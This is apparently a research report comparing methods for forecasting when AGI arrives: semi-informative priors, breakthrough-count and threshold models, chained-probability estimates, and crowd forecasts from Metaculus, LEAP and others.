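Davidson forecasts AGI without listing breakthroughs. The forecast is based on what someone could reasonably believe about AGI if they had been isolated since 1956 and had learned only how much effort had gone into AI and that AGI had not arrived. Davidson defines AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more than it would cost to pay a human.

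The simplest answer uses Laplace's rule of succession, with each year as a trial. By 2020 there had been 64 failures and no success, so the chance of success in the next year was 1/66. The chance of failing in each of the next 16 years was:

65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81 ≈ 0.80

That leaves a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. Davidson rejects this result because the same rule would have given AGI a 50% chance in the first year of research.

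The alternative is to choose a more plausible chance for the first year, 1/X. A second setting, the number of "virtual successes", controls how quickly failures lower the estimate. Davidson favours a value at which AGI has about a 50% chance of arriving within the first X years. With one virtual success, which has this effect, the chance after n failures is:

P(AGI in the next year) = 1/(X + n)

and over the next m years:

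P(AGI within m years) = m/(X − 1 + n + m)

Laplace's rule is the special case X = 2. Davidson's central value is X = 300, which gives a probability of 16/(299 + 64 + 16), or 4.2%, for the 16 years to 2036. X = 100 gives 8.9% and X = 1,000 gives 1.5%.

These results depend much more on X than on the 64 failures. With X = 300, someone in 1956 would have given AGI a 5.1% chance over the next 16 years, so the 64 failures lower the estimate by less than one percentage point. Davidson therefore finds that the lack of AGI by 2020 is evidence against a probability above 15% by 2036 but cannot justify one below 5%. Anyone with a lower figure must have other evidence or have thought before research began that AGI was extremely hard.

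To choose X, Davidson compared AGI with four groups of past developments:

| Reference class | AGI by 2036 | AGI by 2100 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious research field is trying to build | at least 1% | at least 7% | Most |
| Technologies that transform work and society | at most 9% | at most 33% | Some |
| Other exciting technologies now in development | at most 9% | at most 33% | Little |
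| Notable mathematical conjectures | 6% | 25% | Least |

The class of transformative technologies has only two clear members in the past 10,000 years, the Neolithic and Industrial Revolutions. Davidson assumes that such changes are more likely in years with more technological progress, which raises the estimate. Mathematical conjectures are the closest to a count of breakthroughs. Davidson includes them in case AGI needs a deep insight, such as a new algorithm, but doubts that proving a conjecture resembles building AGI. The comparison is also dated because it relies on how long conjectures remained unresolved when mathematicians worked on them without AI.

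The 4% estimate assumes that AI research grows like a typical field, at 4.3% a year. Coefficient Giving's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, a later edition of Davidson's report, explains the adjustment for faster growth. A trial becomes a 1% increase in the total number of researcher-years so far. Papers on AI had grown by about 11% a year, and at that speed the total passes through about 2.5 times as many 1% increases a year as in a typical field. The 64 past years therefore count as about 159 ordinary years of failure, and the 16 future years as about 40 further attempts:

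40/(299 + 159 + 40) ≈ 8%

Faster growth adds to the failures as well as the future attempts, which is why 2.5 times as many trials only doubles the probability.

Davidson's third kind of trial is a 1% increase in the largest amount of computing power used to develop an AI system. The central calculation assumes that five doublings of computing power bring AGI closer by as much as one doubling of research. It gives equal weight to two guesses about the cost of the most expensive training run by 2036, $100 million and $100 billion. The result is about a 10% chance of AGI by 2036. Davidson raises this to 15% after considering how much computation was involved in a human childhood and in all of evolution.

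In the final estimate, Davidson gives 30% of the initial weight to each kind of trial and 10% to AGI being impossible. Weighting the estimates of 4%, 8% and 15% this way gives 8.1%. The full calculation also lowers the weight of versions that made AGI likely by now, and gives 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. The range for 2036 is 1% to 18%, depending on judgments that Davidson calls highly subjective. According to Epoch AI, the framework is called "semi-informative" because it uses so little observational evidence.

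This becomes a serious limitation when the forecast needs updating. With years as trials, 2021 to 2026 count as six more failures, and the chance of AGI by 2036 falls from 4.2% to 10/379, or 2.6%, even though ChatGPT and reasoning models appeared in those years. The model accounts for the absence of AGI but not for progress towards it. Davidson acknowledges this and offers the probabilities as a starting point that should be adjusted for other evidence. A breakthrough count is one way to supply that evidence.

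### When AGI needs several steps

Davidson also tried versions in which AGI requires several goals, each with its own semi-informative prior. Researchers can pursue the goals all at once in some versions and must complete them in order in others. Both kinds make AGI less likely in the first decades of research, because researchers must reach several goals. The probability for 2036 hardly changes, because Davidson makes no assumption about how many of the goals researchers had reached by 2020.

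A small example shows why that matters. Suppose AGI needs two independent goals, each with a 1/100 chance in the first year.

| Period | One goal, X = 300 | Two goals, X = 100 each |
|---|---|---|
| First 10 years | 3.2% | 0.8% |
| 2021–2036, if AGI has not arrived by 2020 | 4.2% | 5.4% |
| 2021–2036, if researchers have reached neither goal | – | 0.8% |
| 2021–2036, if researchers have reached one of the two | – | 8.9% |

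The 5.4% is an average over two situations. Someone who knows that one goal is complete should give AGI an 8.9% chance by 2036, eleven times as much as someone who knows that neither is. This difference is the strongest argument for keeping a list of breakthroughs, but the argument holds only if the forecaster can tell which advances were necessary steps, and a list of important advances does not show which ones were necessary.

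*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) estimates the chance that by 2043 AI will be able to do nearly all valuable tasks at or below the cost of human labor. It names the necessary steps in advance, groups them into software, hardware, and social or political factors, and estimates the chance of completing each by 2043 if the earlier steps succeed. These estimates range from 16% to 95%, and multiplying them gives 0.4%.

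This method doesn't use a breakthrough rate or treat the steps as interchangeable. At the running example's rate of 0.19 a year, the constant-rate model gives a result this low only if the threshold is very high. The chance of at least ten breakthroughs in the 20 years from 2023 is 0.5%, and of at least eleven, 0.2%. Few people who talk about missing breakthroughs have that many in mind. The comparison is loose, though, because some of the steps are not discoveries. A breakthrough count leaves out chip factories and politics, and adding them to the forecast can only make the milestone later.

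The product of many probabilities is also very sensitive to small errors in each one. Six steps at 40% each give 0.4%, while six at 60% give 4.7%. Forecasters can easily set these probabilities too low, because they have to estimate each one as if every earlier step had succeeded. If researchers had found the algorithms and factories had built the chips, AI would probably be advancing quickly and attracting a lot of money, so the later steps would be much more likely than they look today.

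### A threshold fitted to other forecasts

Maresca's model has the most explicit threshold of the four. It concerns transformative AI, which in the paper raises economic growth to 30% a year and replaces human labour. Reaching it requires k technical breakthroughs (n in the paper), and each month is a trial that may produce one.

If the monthly chance of a breakthrough is p, the k-th arrives in month m when that month succeeds and exactly k − 1 of the previous m − 1 months did too. The probability is:

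C(m − 1, k − 1) × p^k × (1 − p)^(m−k)

C(m − 1, k − 1) is the number of ways to choose which earlier months succeeded. This is the negative binomial distribution, the month-by-month equivalent of the gamma distribution for waiting times. Since nobody knows p, Maresca gives it a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1 with two parameters, here r and s. Averaging over p gives the negative beta-binomial distribution:

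P(k-th breakthrough in month m) = C(m − 1, k − 1) × B(r + k, s + m − k)/B(r, s)

B is the beta function, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The mean wait in months is:

mean wait = k(r + s − 1)/(r − 1)

Maresca says that the breakthroughs differ in difficulty, but the standard form of this distribution applies a single unknown value of p to all of them, which treats them as equally hard. If each breakthrough had its own independent difficulty, easy and hard ones would partly offset each other, and the total wait would be less uncertain.

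Maresca also treats the threshold as uncertain, calculating the distribution for every whole number from a minimum to a maximum and averaging the results. The model stops after 60 years and treats any later arrival as if it never happened.

A forecaster could update this model using a list of breakthroughs. The running example has three successes in 192 months. The Jeffreys prior for trials sets r and s to 0.5, and updating it on these data gives r = 3.5 and s = 189.5. The mean wait is then 192/2.5 = 76.8 months, or 6.4 years per breakthrough, the same as in the constant-rate model with a Jeffreys prior. For a threshold of three, the 60-year limit would move about 4% of the probability from "after 2086" to "never".

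Maresca instead chose the parameters to match two existing forecasts, one by Ajeya Cotra and one from Metaculus. The description of the calibration does not state the minimum and maximum number of breakthroughs. Readers could learn little about AI research from them anyway, because different numbers of required breakthroughs can produce very similar forecasts. The wait for one breakthrough at a known rate of one every 12 years has a mean and standard deviation of 12 years. The wait for three breakthroughs has the same mean and standard deviation if the rate is uncertain and follows a gamma distribution with parameters 4 and 12, an average of one every three years. The two forecasts differ most clearly in the first year, when the chance of finishing is 8% with one breakthrough and 0.8% with three.

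This doesn't weaken Maresca's economic argument, which requires only a smooth set of probabilities. In the model, households save more when they expect wealth to determine who controls AI labour. If each household's share of AI labour is proportional to its wealth, the one-year interest rate starts at about 10% with the probabilities based on Cotra's forecast and 16% with those based on Metaculus, compared with about 3% if wealth makes no difference. The Metaculus rate is higher because that forecast places more probability on the next few years. For forecasting AI, however, the model's agreement with Cotra or Metaculus isn't independent evidence, because the dates are an input to the model.

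Maresca also sees the model as a way for people to turn their own beliefs about the number and difficulty of breakthroughs into a probability distribution. Each year without transformative AI, the households in the paper only rule out that year and spread its probability over the remaining possibilities. Maresca suggests that a future version could let households also update on the number of breakthroughs they observe.

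In the running example, such updates would be large. With a threshold of three and a Jeffreys prior, the mean wait in 2026 is 19.2 years. A year without a breakthrough would lengthen it to 20.4 years, while a breakthrough tomorrow would shorten it to 9.1, because it would leave only two to go and would raise the estimated rate.

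## How the forecast depends on the threshold

A forecaster can use a list of past breakthroughs to estimate their rate, but not the threshold. Alexander assumed that AGI needs one more paradigm, and the last example above used three more breakthroughs, but Alexander's list gives no reason to prefer either number. The table applies the constant-rate model to the running example at its best-fitting rate, 3/16 a year. All calculations below for the running example and the small worked models are original to this report.

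| Further breakthroughs needed (k) | Mean wait (years) | Chance within 5 years | Chance within 10 years | Chance within 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3 | 61% | 85% | 98% |
| 2 | 10.7 | 24% | 56% | 89% |
| 3 | 16.0 | 7% | 29% | 72% |
| 5 | 26.7 | 0.3% | 4% | 32% |

The mean wait is proportional to k, the number of breakthroughs required, because each one adds 5.3 years on average. As k rises, the chance of reaching the milestone by a near date falls much faster than the mean wait grows, because more breakthroughs have to fit into the same period. Under the model, the average number of breakthroughs in the next ten years is 1.9, so one is likely but five are unlikely.

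Over a very short period, the chance of at least k breakthroughs is roughly (λt)^k/k!, so requiring one more breakthrough cuts the chance by a large factor. Within one year, the chance is 17% for at least one breakthrough, 1.6% for at least two and 0.1% for at least three.

Two people who agree on the rate but not the threshold can therefore give similar forecasts for distant dates but very different ones for near dates. Raising k from one to three lowers the 20-year chance by about a quarter, but it cuts the five-year chance to a ninth. Using the Jeffreys prior to allow for uncertainty about the rate reduces the effect of the threshold only a little. The ten-year chances for one, two, three and five breakthroughs become 82%, 57%, 36% and 11%.

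### Lindy's law for several breakthroughs

Astral Codex Ten applies Lindy's law to a single new paradigm. Extending it to k breakthroughs requires an assumption about how they relate to each other, and the simplest is that they all come at the same unknown rate. If T years have passed since the last one, the chance of at least one more within t years is t/(T + t). The chance of a second within the same t years, given the first, is again t/(T + t). The first breakthrough uses up some of the time, but it is also evidence that the rate is fast, and the two effects cancel exactly. So:

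P(k breakthroughs within t years) = (t/(T + t))^k

For advances as big as the transformer, T is nine years:

| Further breakthroughs needed | 25% chance by | 50% chance by | 75% chance by | Chance within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years | 53% |
| 2 | 9 years | 22 years | 58 years | 28% |
| 3 | 15 years | 35 years | 89 years | 15% |
| 5 | 28 years | 61 years | 152 years | 4% |

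The median wait is nine years for one breakthrough but 35 years for three, rather than 27, because a typical average gap between breakthroughs is longer than nine years. Under this version of the law, the average gap is as likely to be longer than 13 years as shorter, so each additional breakthrough adds about 13 years to the median.

Alexander's argument that the wait may be only a few years depends heavily on the threshold. The chance reaches 25% in 2029 for one paradigm as big as the transformer, in 2035 for two and in 2041 for three. Someone who thinks language models lack two or three separate things can accept Lindy's law and still reject Alexander's conclusion.

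### Matching the threshold to the list

A threshold has no meaning without a list that shows how big a breakthrough is. Suppose a second list-maker divides progress more finely and records c times as many breakthroughs in the same period. The rate is then cλ, and the milestone needs ck of the smaller breakthroughs:

mean wait = ck/(cλ) = k/λ

standard deviation = √(ck)/(cλ) = (√k/λ)/√c

Splitting each breakthrough into c smaller ones leaves the mean wait unchanged but divides the standard deviation by √c. If each breakthrough in the running example were counted as four smaller ones, there would be 12 in 16 years, and the threshold would rise from three to 12. The mean wait would still be 16 years, but the standard deviation would fall from 9.2 years to 4.6, and the chance of reaching the threshold within ten years would fall from 29% to 8%.

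However, splitting breakthroughs into smaller ones narrows the forecast's spread only if the smaller ones arrive independently, so that quick and slow ones offset each other. If all four parts of a breakthrough always arrived together, the finer list would contain no new information and the standard deviation should stay at 9.2 years. Real lists probably fall between these two cases, because many of their entries build on earlier ones.

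Taking the threshold from one list and the rate from another causes a larger error. Between 2015 and 2024, Alexander lists three breakthroughs and the commenter on Newman's post lists seven, which gives rates of 0.3 and 0.7 a year. (Alexander's rate is higher here than in the running example because these ten years leave out the quiet periods at either end.) Now suppose a forecaster thinks that AGI needs two more breakthroughs of the size on Alexander's list, but looks up the rate on the commenter's list:

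| Threshold | Rate | Mean wait | Chance within 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, on Alexander's scale | 0.3 a year, from Alexander | 6.7 years | 44% |
| 2, on Alexander's scale | 0.7 a year, from the commenter | 2.9 years | 86% |

The mismatch makes the forecast wait too short by a factor of 7/3, the ratio of the two counts. To use the commenter's rate, the forecaster would have to raise the threshold to about 4.7 breakthroughs. The opposite mistake is just as easy to make and gives too long a wait. Five breakthroughs on the commenter's scale take 7.1 years on average, but dividing five by Alexander's rate gives 16.7 years.

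### Where thresholds come from

Most public statements about missing breakthroughs do not specify how big those breakthroughs would be. Hassabis was more specific in December 2025, when he said that AGI would probably need one or two more big breakthroughs, at a "Transformer level or AlphaGo level", in addition to scaling (Axios, *Transformative AI is coming, and so are the risks*, 2025). AlphaGo is the DeepMind system that beat one of the world's best players of the board game Go in 2016.

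Neither Alexander's list nor the commenter's includes AlphaGo, so neither quite matches Hassabis's scale. Adding AlphaGo to Alexander's three breakthroughs since 2010 gives a rate of one every four years. At that rate, two more would take eight years on average, which is within the five to ten years Hassabis gave for AGI at the time. But if AlphaGo and the transformer are the only advances of that size since 2010, the rate is one every eight years, and two more would take 16 years on average.

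Hassabis's number used to be much higher. In 2018 he called deep learning one component of the solution and thought AI might need "another dozen or half-a-dozen breakthroughs" like it, according to Mind Matters (2018). It has also fallen recently. In January 2026 he told Kantrowitz that scaling existing ideas might be enough, but that if pressed he would bet on needing one or two more big innovations. By April, in Y Combinator's *Demis Hassabis*, he gave about 50-50 odds that any big ideas were missing, and doubted there were more than two.

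Hassabis's date for AGI moved closer over the same months. Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026) reports that in May he attributed the change to growing confidence that the industry had found the right technical path. This suggests that at least part of the shift came from a lower threshold rather than faster breakthroughs.

Lists of missing abilities give larger numbers of breakthroughs. Hassabis told Y Combinator that AGI would require continual learning, long-term reasoning, some aspects of memory and more consistent performance. The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions* reports a similar list of four major advances from another interview. In the World Economic Forum's transcript of a Davos panel, by contrast, the "one or two missing ingredients" are linked to scientific creativity, meaning the ability to ask a new question or propose a new theory.

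Four missing abilities may be consistent with one or two missing ideas. A model that learned continually from experience might get better memory from the same technique, and Hassabis thinks scaling and small innovations might supply everything on the list. One ability could also take several breakthroughs. But a forecaster who set the threshold at four because the list has four abilities would get a mean wait of 21 years in the running example and a 12% chance of reaching the milestone within ten years, compared with 5.3 years and 85% for a single idea.

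Some forecasters think no further breakthroughs are needed. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, was on the same panel at Davos and did not name any. He expects AI models that write code and do AI research to help develop the next models faster. On this view, chip manufacturing, training time and other steps that AI can't easily accelerate limit the pace. The threshold is then zero, and counting breakthroughs doesn't help forecast the date.

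Disagreement about whether the threshold is zero can have little effect on the forecast. In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?* (2022), Marcus put the chance that AI needs one at 90%, compared with Alexander's 60%. If the shift is a single breakthrough at the running example's rate, the chance that everything needed will be in place within ten years is 86% with Marcus's probability (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.85) and 91% with Alexander's. If the shift has to be as big as deep learning, the gap is wider, and Lindy's law gives 45% and 63%. In both cases, the size and number of the missing breakthroughs affect the forecast more than the probability that any are missing.

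The threshold can also come from a guess at the share of breakthroughs already found, as in the Median Group's model. In the running example, a guess of 75% gives a threshold of one and an 85% chance of reaching the milestone within ten years, while a guess of 37.5% gives a threshold of five and a 4% chance.

### Whether the number left falls

If the threshold counts the breakthroughs still missing, it should fall as breakthroughs arrive. Otherwise, the forecast date keeps moving later. At the running example's rate, someone who thought in 2010 that AGI was two breakthroughs away would have expected it around 2021. If they still think it is two breakthroughs away in 2026, they now expect it around 2037, even though three breakthroughs have arrived since 2010.

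People argued about this in the comments on *Consider chilling out in 2028*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong about whether fear of imminent AGI reflects the evidence. One commenter thought AI was missing about one key breakthrough, which would close at least half the remaining distance to AGI, with a number of smaller tweaks to follow. The post's author replied that for as long as they had known the community, people in it had feared that AGI was one clever idea, or "two key insights", away.

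Another commenter defended the guess, arguing that someone who said "two" in 2010 and "one" in 2025 could have been right both times, because transformers, or whatever else made the GPT models possible, arrived in between.

On Alexander's list, the second breakthrough after 2010 came in 2022 and did not bring AGI, so the 2010 guess of two was wrong by that count. The guess can still be right only if "key" means something so large that the transformer alone qualifies. That definition makes the forecast later, because with one key insight in 15 years, the last one should take another 15 on average.

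The commenter who expected one more breakthrough would have estimated four or five a year earlier, most of them unknown. One of those had since arrived with reasoning models that could mostly handle tasks with several steps, which left three or four. The estimate fell the rest of the way because a year of experiments, benchmarks and reading had convinced the commenter that one specific idea would be enough.

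Hassabis's estimates follow the same pattern. His estimate of how many breakthroughs were still needed fell from at least six in 2018 to at most two in 2025. New breakthroughs alone would explain that drop only if there had been at least four, but Alexander lists only two in those years. The commenter on Newman's post lists three, or four if the scaling hypothesis counts as later than 2018. In both cases, changes of mind about what was missing probably lowered the threshold at least as much as new breakthroughs did. Those changes of mind may be well founded, but counting past breakthroughs is not a way to check them.

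After a breakthrough, how much a forecaster should lower their estimate of the number remaining also depends on what they believed about the total. A breakthrough that doesn't bring AGI rules out the smallest totals, which pushes the estimate back up.

| Belief about the total number needed | Effect of one more breakthrough on the expected number left |
|---|---|
| The total is known | Falls by 1 |
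| Every total up to some maximum is equally likely | Falls by 1/2 |
| Each breakthrough is equally likely to be the last one needed | No change |

Someone with the last belief, who gives every breakthrough a 50% chance of being the final one, will always expect to need two more. This is consistent, but it makes the count useless as a measure of progress, because the wait for AGI is memoryless. In the running example, the mean wait is 10.7 years whether researchers have made three breakthroughs or thirty.

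### Giving the threshold a distribution

A forecaster who is unsure of k can give each value a probability and average the results. Hassabis's April statement nearly does this, with a 50% chance that no big idea is missing. If we split the other 50% evenly between one idea and two, the running example gives this chance that all the necessary ideas will exist within ten years:

0.5 + 0.25 × 0.85 + 0.25 × 0.56 ≈ 85%

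This is higher than the chance of AGI within ten years, because a threshold of zero counts as immediate success in the first term. Building larger models takes time even if no idea is missing.

Averaging the forecast over several possible thresholds gives a different answer from using the average threshold. Suppose every threshold from one to five is equally likely, so that the average is three. The chance of reaching the milestone within ten years is then 37%, compared with 29% for a threshold of exactly three, because thresholds of one and two raise the chance by more than thresholds of four and five lower it.

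The uncertainty in the waiting time can also be split into its sources. If the rate is known, the variance of the wait is:

Var(wait) = E[k]/λ² + Var(k)/λ²

Here E[k] is the average threshold and Var(k) is its variance. The first term comes from the randomness of the gaps, and the second from not knowing k. If thresholds from one to five are equally likely, E[k] is 3 and Var(k) is 2, so uncertainty about the threshold accounts for 40% of the total variance.

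If the rate is uncertain too, let m = 1/λ be the true average gap between breakthroughs. The variance then has four parts:

Var(wait) = E[k] E[m²] + E[k]² Var(m) + Var(k) E[m]² + Var(k) Var(m)

With the Jeffreys prior, the running example gives m a mean of 6.4 years and a variance of 27.3, so E[m²] is 68.3.

| Source of uncertainty | Calculation | Variance (years²) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random gaps | 3 × 68.3 | 205 | 35% |
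| Unknown rate | 3² × 27.3 | 246 | 42% |
| Unknown threshold | 2 × 6.4² | 82 | 14% |
| Rate and threshold together | 2 × 27.3 | 55 | 9% |

The forecast wait has a mean of 19 years and a standard deviation of 24. Uncertainty about the rate of breakthroughs contributes more to this spread than uncertainty about the threshold, mainly because very slow rates produce extremely long waits, which account for most of the variance. For near dates, the two matter about equally. Raising the threshold from one breakthrough to five lowers the chance of reaching the milestone within ten years from 85% to 4%. With a threshold of three, moving the rate from the top to the bottom of its 95% interval lowers that chance from 91% to under 1%.

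Each additional year of data narrows the range of plausible breakthrough rates, but a forecaster learns little about the threshold unless the milestone arrives or several breakthroughs occur without producing it.

*Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* shows how an unknown threshold can spread a judgment-based forecast over many decades. It gives AGI a 3–10% chance of arriving in the next 10 to 15 years and a 40–45% chance in the 45 or so years after that, with a median around 2075. Its author thinks some ideas are missing but does not know how many, so finding them might take only a couple of decades.

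### Any three breakthroughs or these three problems

The constant-rate model treats breakthroughs as interchangeable. But people who list missing abilities usually mean that AGI needs all of them, so a second breakthrough in memory would not make up for a missing one in planning.

Suppose AGI needs solutions to three named problems. A separate group works on each, and each solution takes 16 years on average, with memoryless waits. At the start, a solution to any of the three arrives at a rate of 3/16 a year, the same as in the running example. After the first solution, only two groups are still working on something AGI needs, and the rate falls to 2/16. After the second, it falls to 1/16. The total wait is:

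16/3 + 16/2 + 16/1 ≈ 29.3 years

Three interchangeable breakthroughs take 16 years at the same starting rate, because the rate never falls. The chance that all k named problems are solved within t years, when each takes m years on average, is:

P(all k solved within t years) = (1 − e^(−t/m))^k

The table sets m so that the starting rate is always 3/16 a year.

| k | Mean wait, any k breakthroughs | Mean wait, k named problems | Chance within 10 years, any k | Chance within 10 years, k named |
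|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3 years | 5.3 years | 85% | 85% |
| 2 | 10.7 years | 16.0 years | 56% | 37% |
| 3 | 16.0 years | 29.3 years | 29% | 10% |
| 5 | 26.7 years | 60.9 years | 4% | 0.3% |

Suppose breakthroughs keep arriving at 3/16 a year, and each is equally likely to solve any of the three problems, including those already solved. Solving all three then takes 5.5 breakthroughs on average. A forecaster who uses the constant-rate model for three named problems should therefore set the threshold at about 5.5 to get the right mean.

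The named-problem model may be too pessimistic, because researchers move to other problems after solving one. If they all move to the remaining problems, and the rate of solving those rises in proportion, the total rate stays at 3/16 per year and the three problems take 16 years. Extra researchers usually help less than proportionally, so the answer is probably between 16 and 29 years. But if work on each problem can start only after the previous one is solved, and each still takes 16 years, the total is 48 years.

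### Multiplying the steps

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took naming the steps furthest. Their 0.4% estimate for 2043 is the product of ten probabilities, each conditional on the earlier steps:

| Step, by 2043 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% |
| They find a way for AGI to learn faster than humans | 40% |
| AGI costs less than $25 an hour to run, per human equivalent | 16% |
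| Companies invent cheap, good robots and produce them at scale | 60% |
| Chip and power production grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay, such as by warning people to slow down | 90% |
| Wars do not derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% |
| Severe depressions do not derail progress | 95% |

Only the first two steps closely resemble the breakthroughs on Alexander's list, and together they have a 24% chance. The next three, which concern costs, robots and production, have a combined chance of 4.4%, and the last five have a combined chance of 38%. The total is therefore low more because of hardware and manufacturing than because of missing ideas.

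Even so, 24% is low by the standard of past breakthroughs. The running example gives an 89% chance of any two breakthroughs in the 20 years from 2023, and a 72% chance of solving two named problems with the same starting rate. A forecaster would need a threshold between five and six breakthroughs to bring the chance down to 24%.

The 16% for running costs is the lowest number in the table. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders start from the human brain, which they estimate performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations per second. They think there is an 80% chance that AGI would need between one ten-thousandth and 10,000 times as much computation. They also estimate that today's computers are about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than brains, and expect hardware to improve by a factor of at most about 100 within 15 years. Even then, AGI would cost too much to run unless its software needed far less computation than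 the brain.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that multiplying ten probabilities is almost bound to give a low result. They consider two ways this could be unfair. A chain of steps may leave out other routes to the goal, and forecasters may estimate each step as if the earlier ones had not succeeded. They say they avoid both mistakes. Their steps are generic and do not assume a particular algorithm, and they expect a world close to AGI to build chip factories and power plants much faster than today's world does. But they also expect the risk of war and strict regulation to rise as AGI approaches, which would make some later steps harder.

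One critic objected that strength in one area can make up for weakness in another, so very efficient algorithms could make up for expensive chips. If five independent quantities are each equally likely to be above or below average, the chance that all five are above average is 1/32, or about 3%. But if they are also normally distributed, their total is above average half the time.

The reply was that the probabilities are conditional on the earlier steps. Conditional probabilities account for steps that influence each other and give the right chance that every step succeeds, but they do not fully answer the critic's objection that AGI may not need every step to succeed. The cost step allows for some compensation because it combines uncertainty about software with uncertainty about hardware, but the method has no similar allowance between steps. A new algorithm that fell short on fast learning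 would fail the second step even if it were extremely cheap to run.

A fixed deadline also makes the probability of the second step depend heavily on when the first one succeeds. In the discussion that followed, the paper's defence of the 40% for fast learning was that AGI invented in 2038 would have only four years to learn nearly every human task. If the algorithms had existed in 2023, learning speed would not have been an obstacle. A single percentage has to average over all the possible dates. A model of waiting times handles this directly, because time spent on the first step is no longer available for the second.

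The milestone's definition also determines which steps belong in the product. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders deliberately exclude AGI that is superhuman but expensive. If the question is only whether AI will be able to learn nearly all human tasks, at any price and without robots, we can drop the three steps on costs, robots and production. With the other seven probabilities unchanged, the estimate rises from 0.4% to 9%.

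## How the results compare with crowd forecasts

The running example gives a median wait of just under four years for one further breakthrough and about 25 years for five. Crowd forecasts of AGI span much the same range, so whether the two methods agree depends on the choice of crowd and threshold.

### The latest figures

Around July 2026, two AGI questions were open on Metaculus. The first is about when someone will announce a "weakly general" AI system. The system must be a single program that can pass a Turing test (a conversation in which judges try to tell it from a person), solve language puzzles that need common sense, do well on the mathematics section of a US college entrance exam, and learn the 1984 video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The second is about a general AI system, which must pass harder tests, including tests of robotics, expert knowledge and programming. A play-money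 market on Manifold, *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?*, copies the second question. It specifies a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and others. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the panel's answers from 20 April to 11 May 2026. LEAP defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. The panel forecast when more than half of its members would agree that such a system exists.

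Samotsvety (2023), a group of experienced forecasters, used another version of the Turing test. The AI must match someone who is more knowledgeable than 95% of the population and can consult experts. In January 2023, eight members forecast when an AI would pass this test.

| Forecast | Made | Median | 25% chance by | 75% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | about July 2026 | September 2027 | September 2026 | November 2029 |
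| Metaculus, general AI | about July 2026 | November 2030 | March 2028 | October 2036 |
| LEAP experts, if AGI comes before 2100 | spring 2026 | 2050 | 2039 | 2065 |
| LEAP superforecasters, if AGI comes before 2100 | spring 2026 | 2047 | – | – |
| Samotsvety | January 2023 | 2041 | – | – |

Superforecasters are people with an unusually good forecasting record. They and the experts both gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100, and the dates in the table apply only if it does. The experts' answers therefore imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80%) and an overall median in the late 2050s.

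The Samotsvety date is an average of eight medians that range from 2034 to 2060. The members' average probabilities were 31% by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100.

The expected date in the Manifold market was 2036, about six years later than the Metaculus median for the same criteria. But an expected date is a mean, and very late dates pull the mean past the median, so the two crowds may disagree by much less than six years.

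### How much the definition explains

Differences in definition explain part of why LEAP's date is 20 years later than Metaculus's. LEAP requires excellence in every non-physical occupation, a product on the market and a limit on cost, whereas the Metaculus system only has to pass a fixed set of tests. However, Metaculus requires robotic skills and LEAP does not, which should make the LEAP date earlier.

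LEAP also counts AGI as achieved only if a majority of the panel agrees that it has been. A commenter on *Introducing LEAP* criticised a related question, which asked what percentage of panellists would choose each of several scenarios for AI progress. The commenter doubted that the answers were probabilities, since someone could be fairly sure of a scenario and still expect many panellists to reject it. The AGI question does ask for a probability, but panellists who expect their colleagues to be slow to recognise AGI should still give a later date.

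The largest known effect of a definition on forecasts comes from the AI Impacts survey of researchers, whose latest round took place in December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the median date was 2042 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people (high-level machine intelligence, or HLMI), but 2098 for when every occupation can be automated. Such machines could presumably do every job, so the 56-year gap does not follow from the definitions alone. The survey team does not know why it is so large.

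People also respond less to the content of a definition than one might expect. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) report asking researchers in 2019 when machines would do over 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the typical person paid to do them. The median answer was 2060. Their reanalysis of answers from 2016 about a much harder milestone, machines that do every task, gave a slightly earlier median of 2058.

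The form of the question had a clearer effect. Some respondents gave the years in which the probability would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and others gave the probability for fixed years. Zhang and colleagues estimate that asking for years shortened forecasts by 57%. Sarma and colleagues put the effect of such framing at 10 to 15 years, even when the definition stays the same.

Forecasts also depend on who is asked. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports an AI Digest survey of 421 people, mostly followers of the site's newsletter and social media account. The survey used the same wording for HLMI as AI Impacts and ran at roughly the same time, but its median forecast was 2030, 12 years earlier than AI Impacts' median of 2042.

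### The threshold implied by a crowd forecast

A forecaster who counts breakthroughs can work backwards from a crowd's dates to the rate and threshold that would produce them. The conversions and examples in this section are this report's own calculations and do not describe how LEAP's experts reasoned.

The experts' quartiles are 13, 24 and 39 years after 2026. If AGI needs two breakthroughs and the mean gap between breakthroughs is m years, the chance that it arrives within t years is:

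P = 1 − e^(−t/m) × (1 + t/m)

This reaches 25%, 50% and 75% when t/m is 0.96, 1.68 and 2.69. With a mean gap of 14 years, the quartiles are 13, 23 and 38 years, close to the experts' own. But other thresholds also work:

| Model | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts | 13 years | 24 years | 39 years |
| Two breakthroughs, known mean gap of 14 years | 13 years | 23 years | 38 years |
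| Five breakthroughs, known mean gap of 5.3 years | 18 years | 25 years | 33 years |
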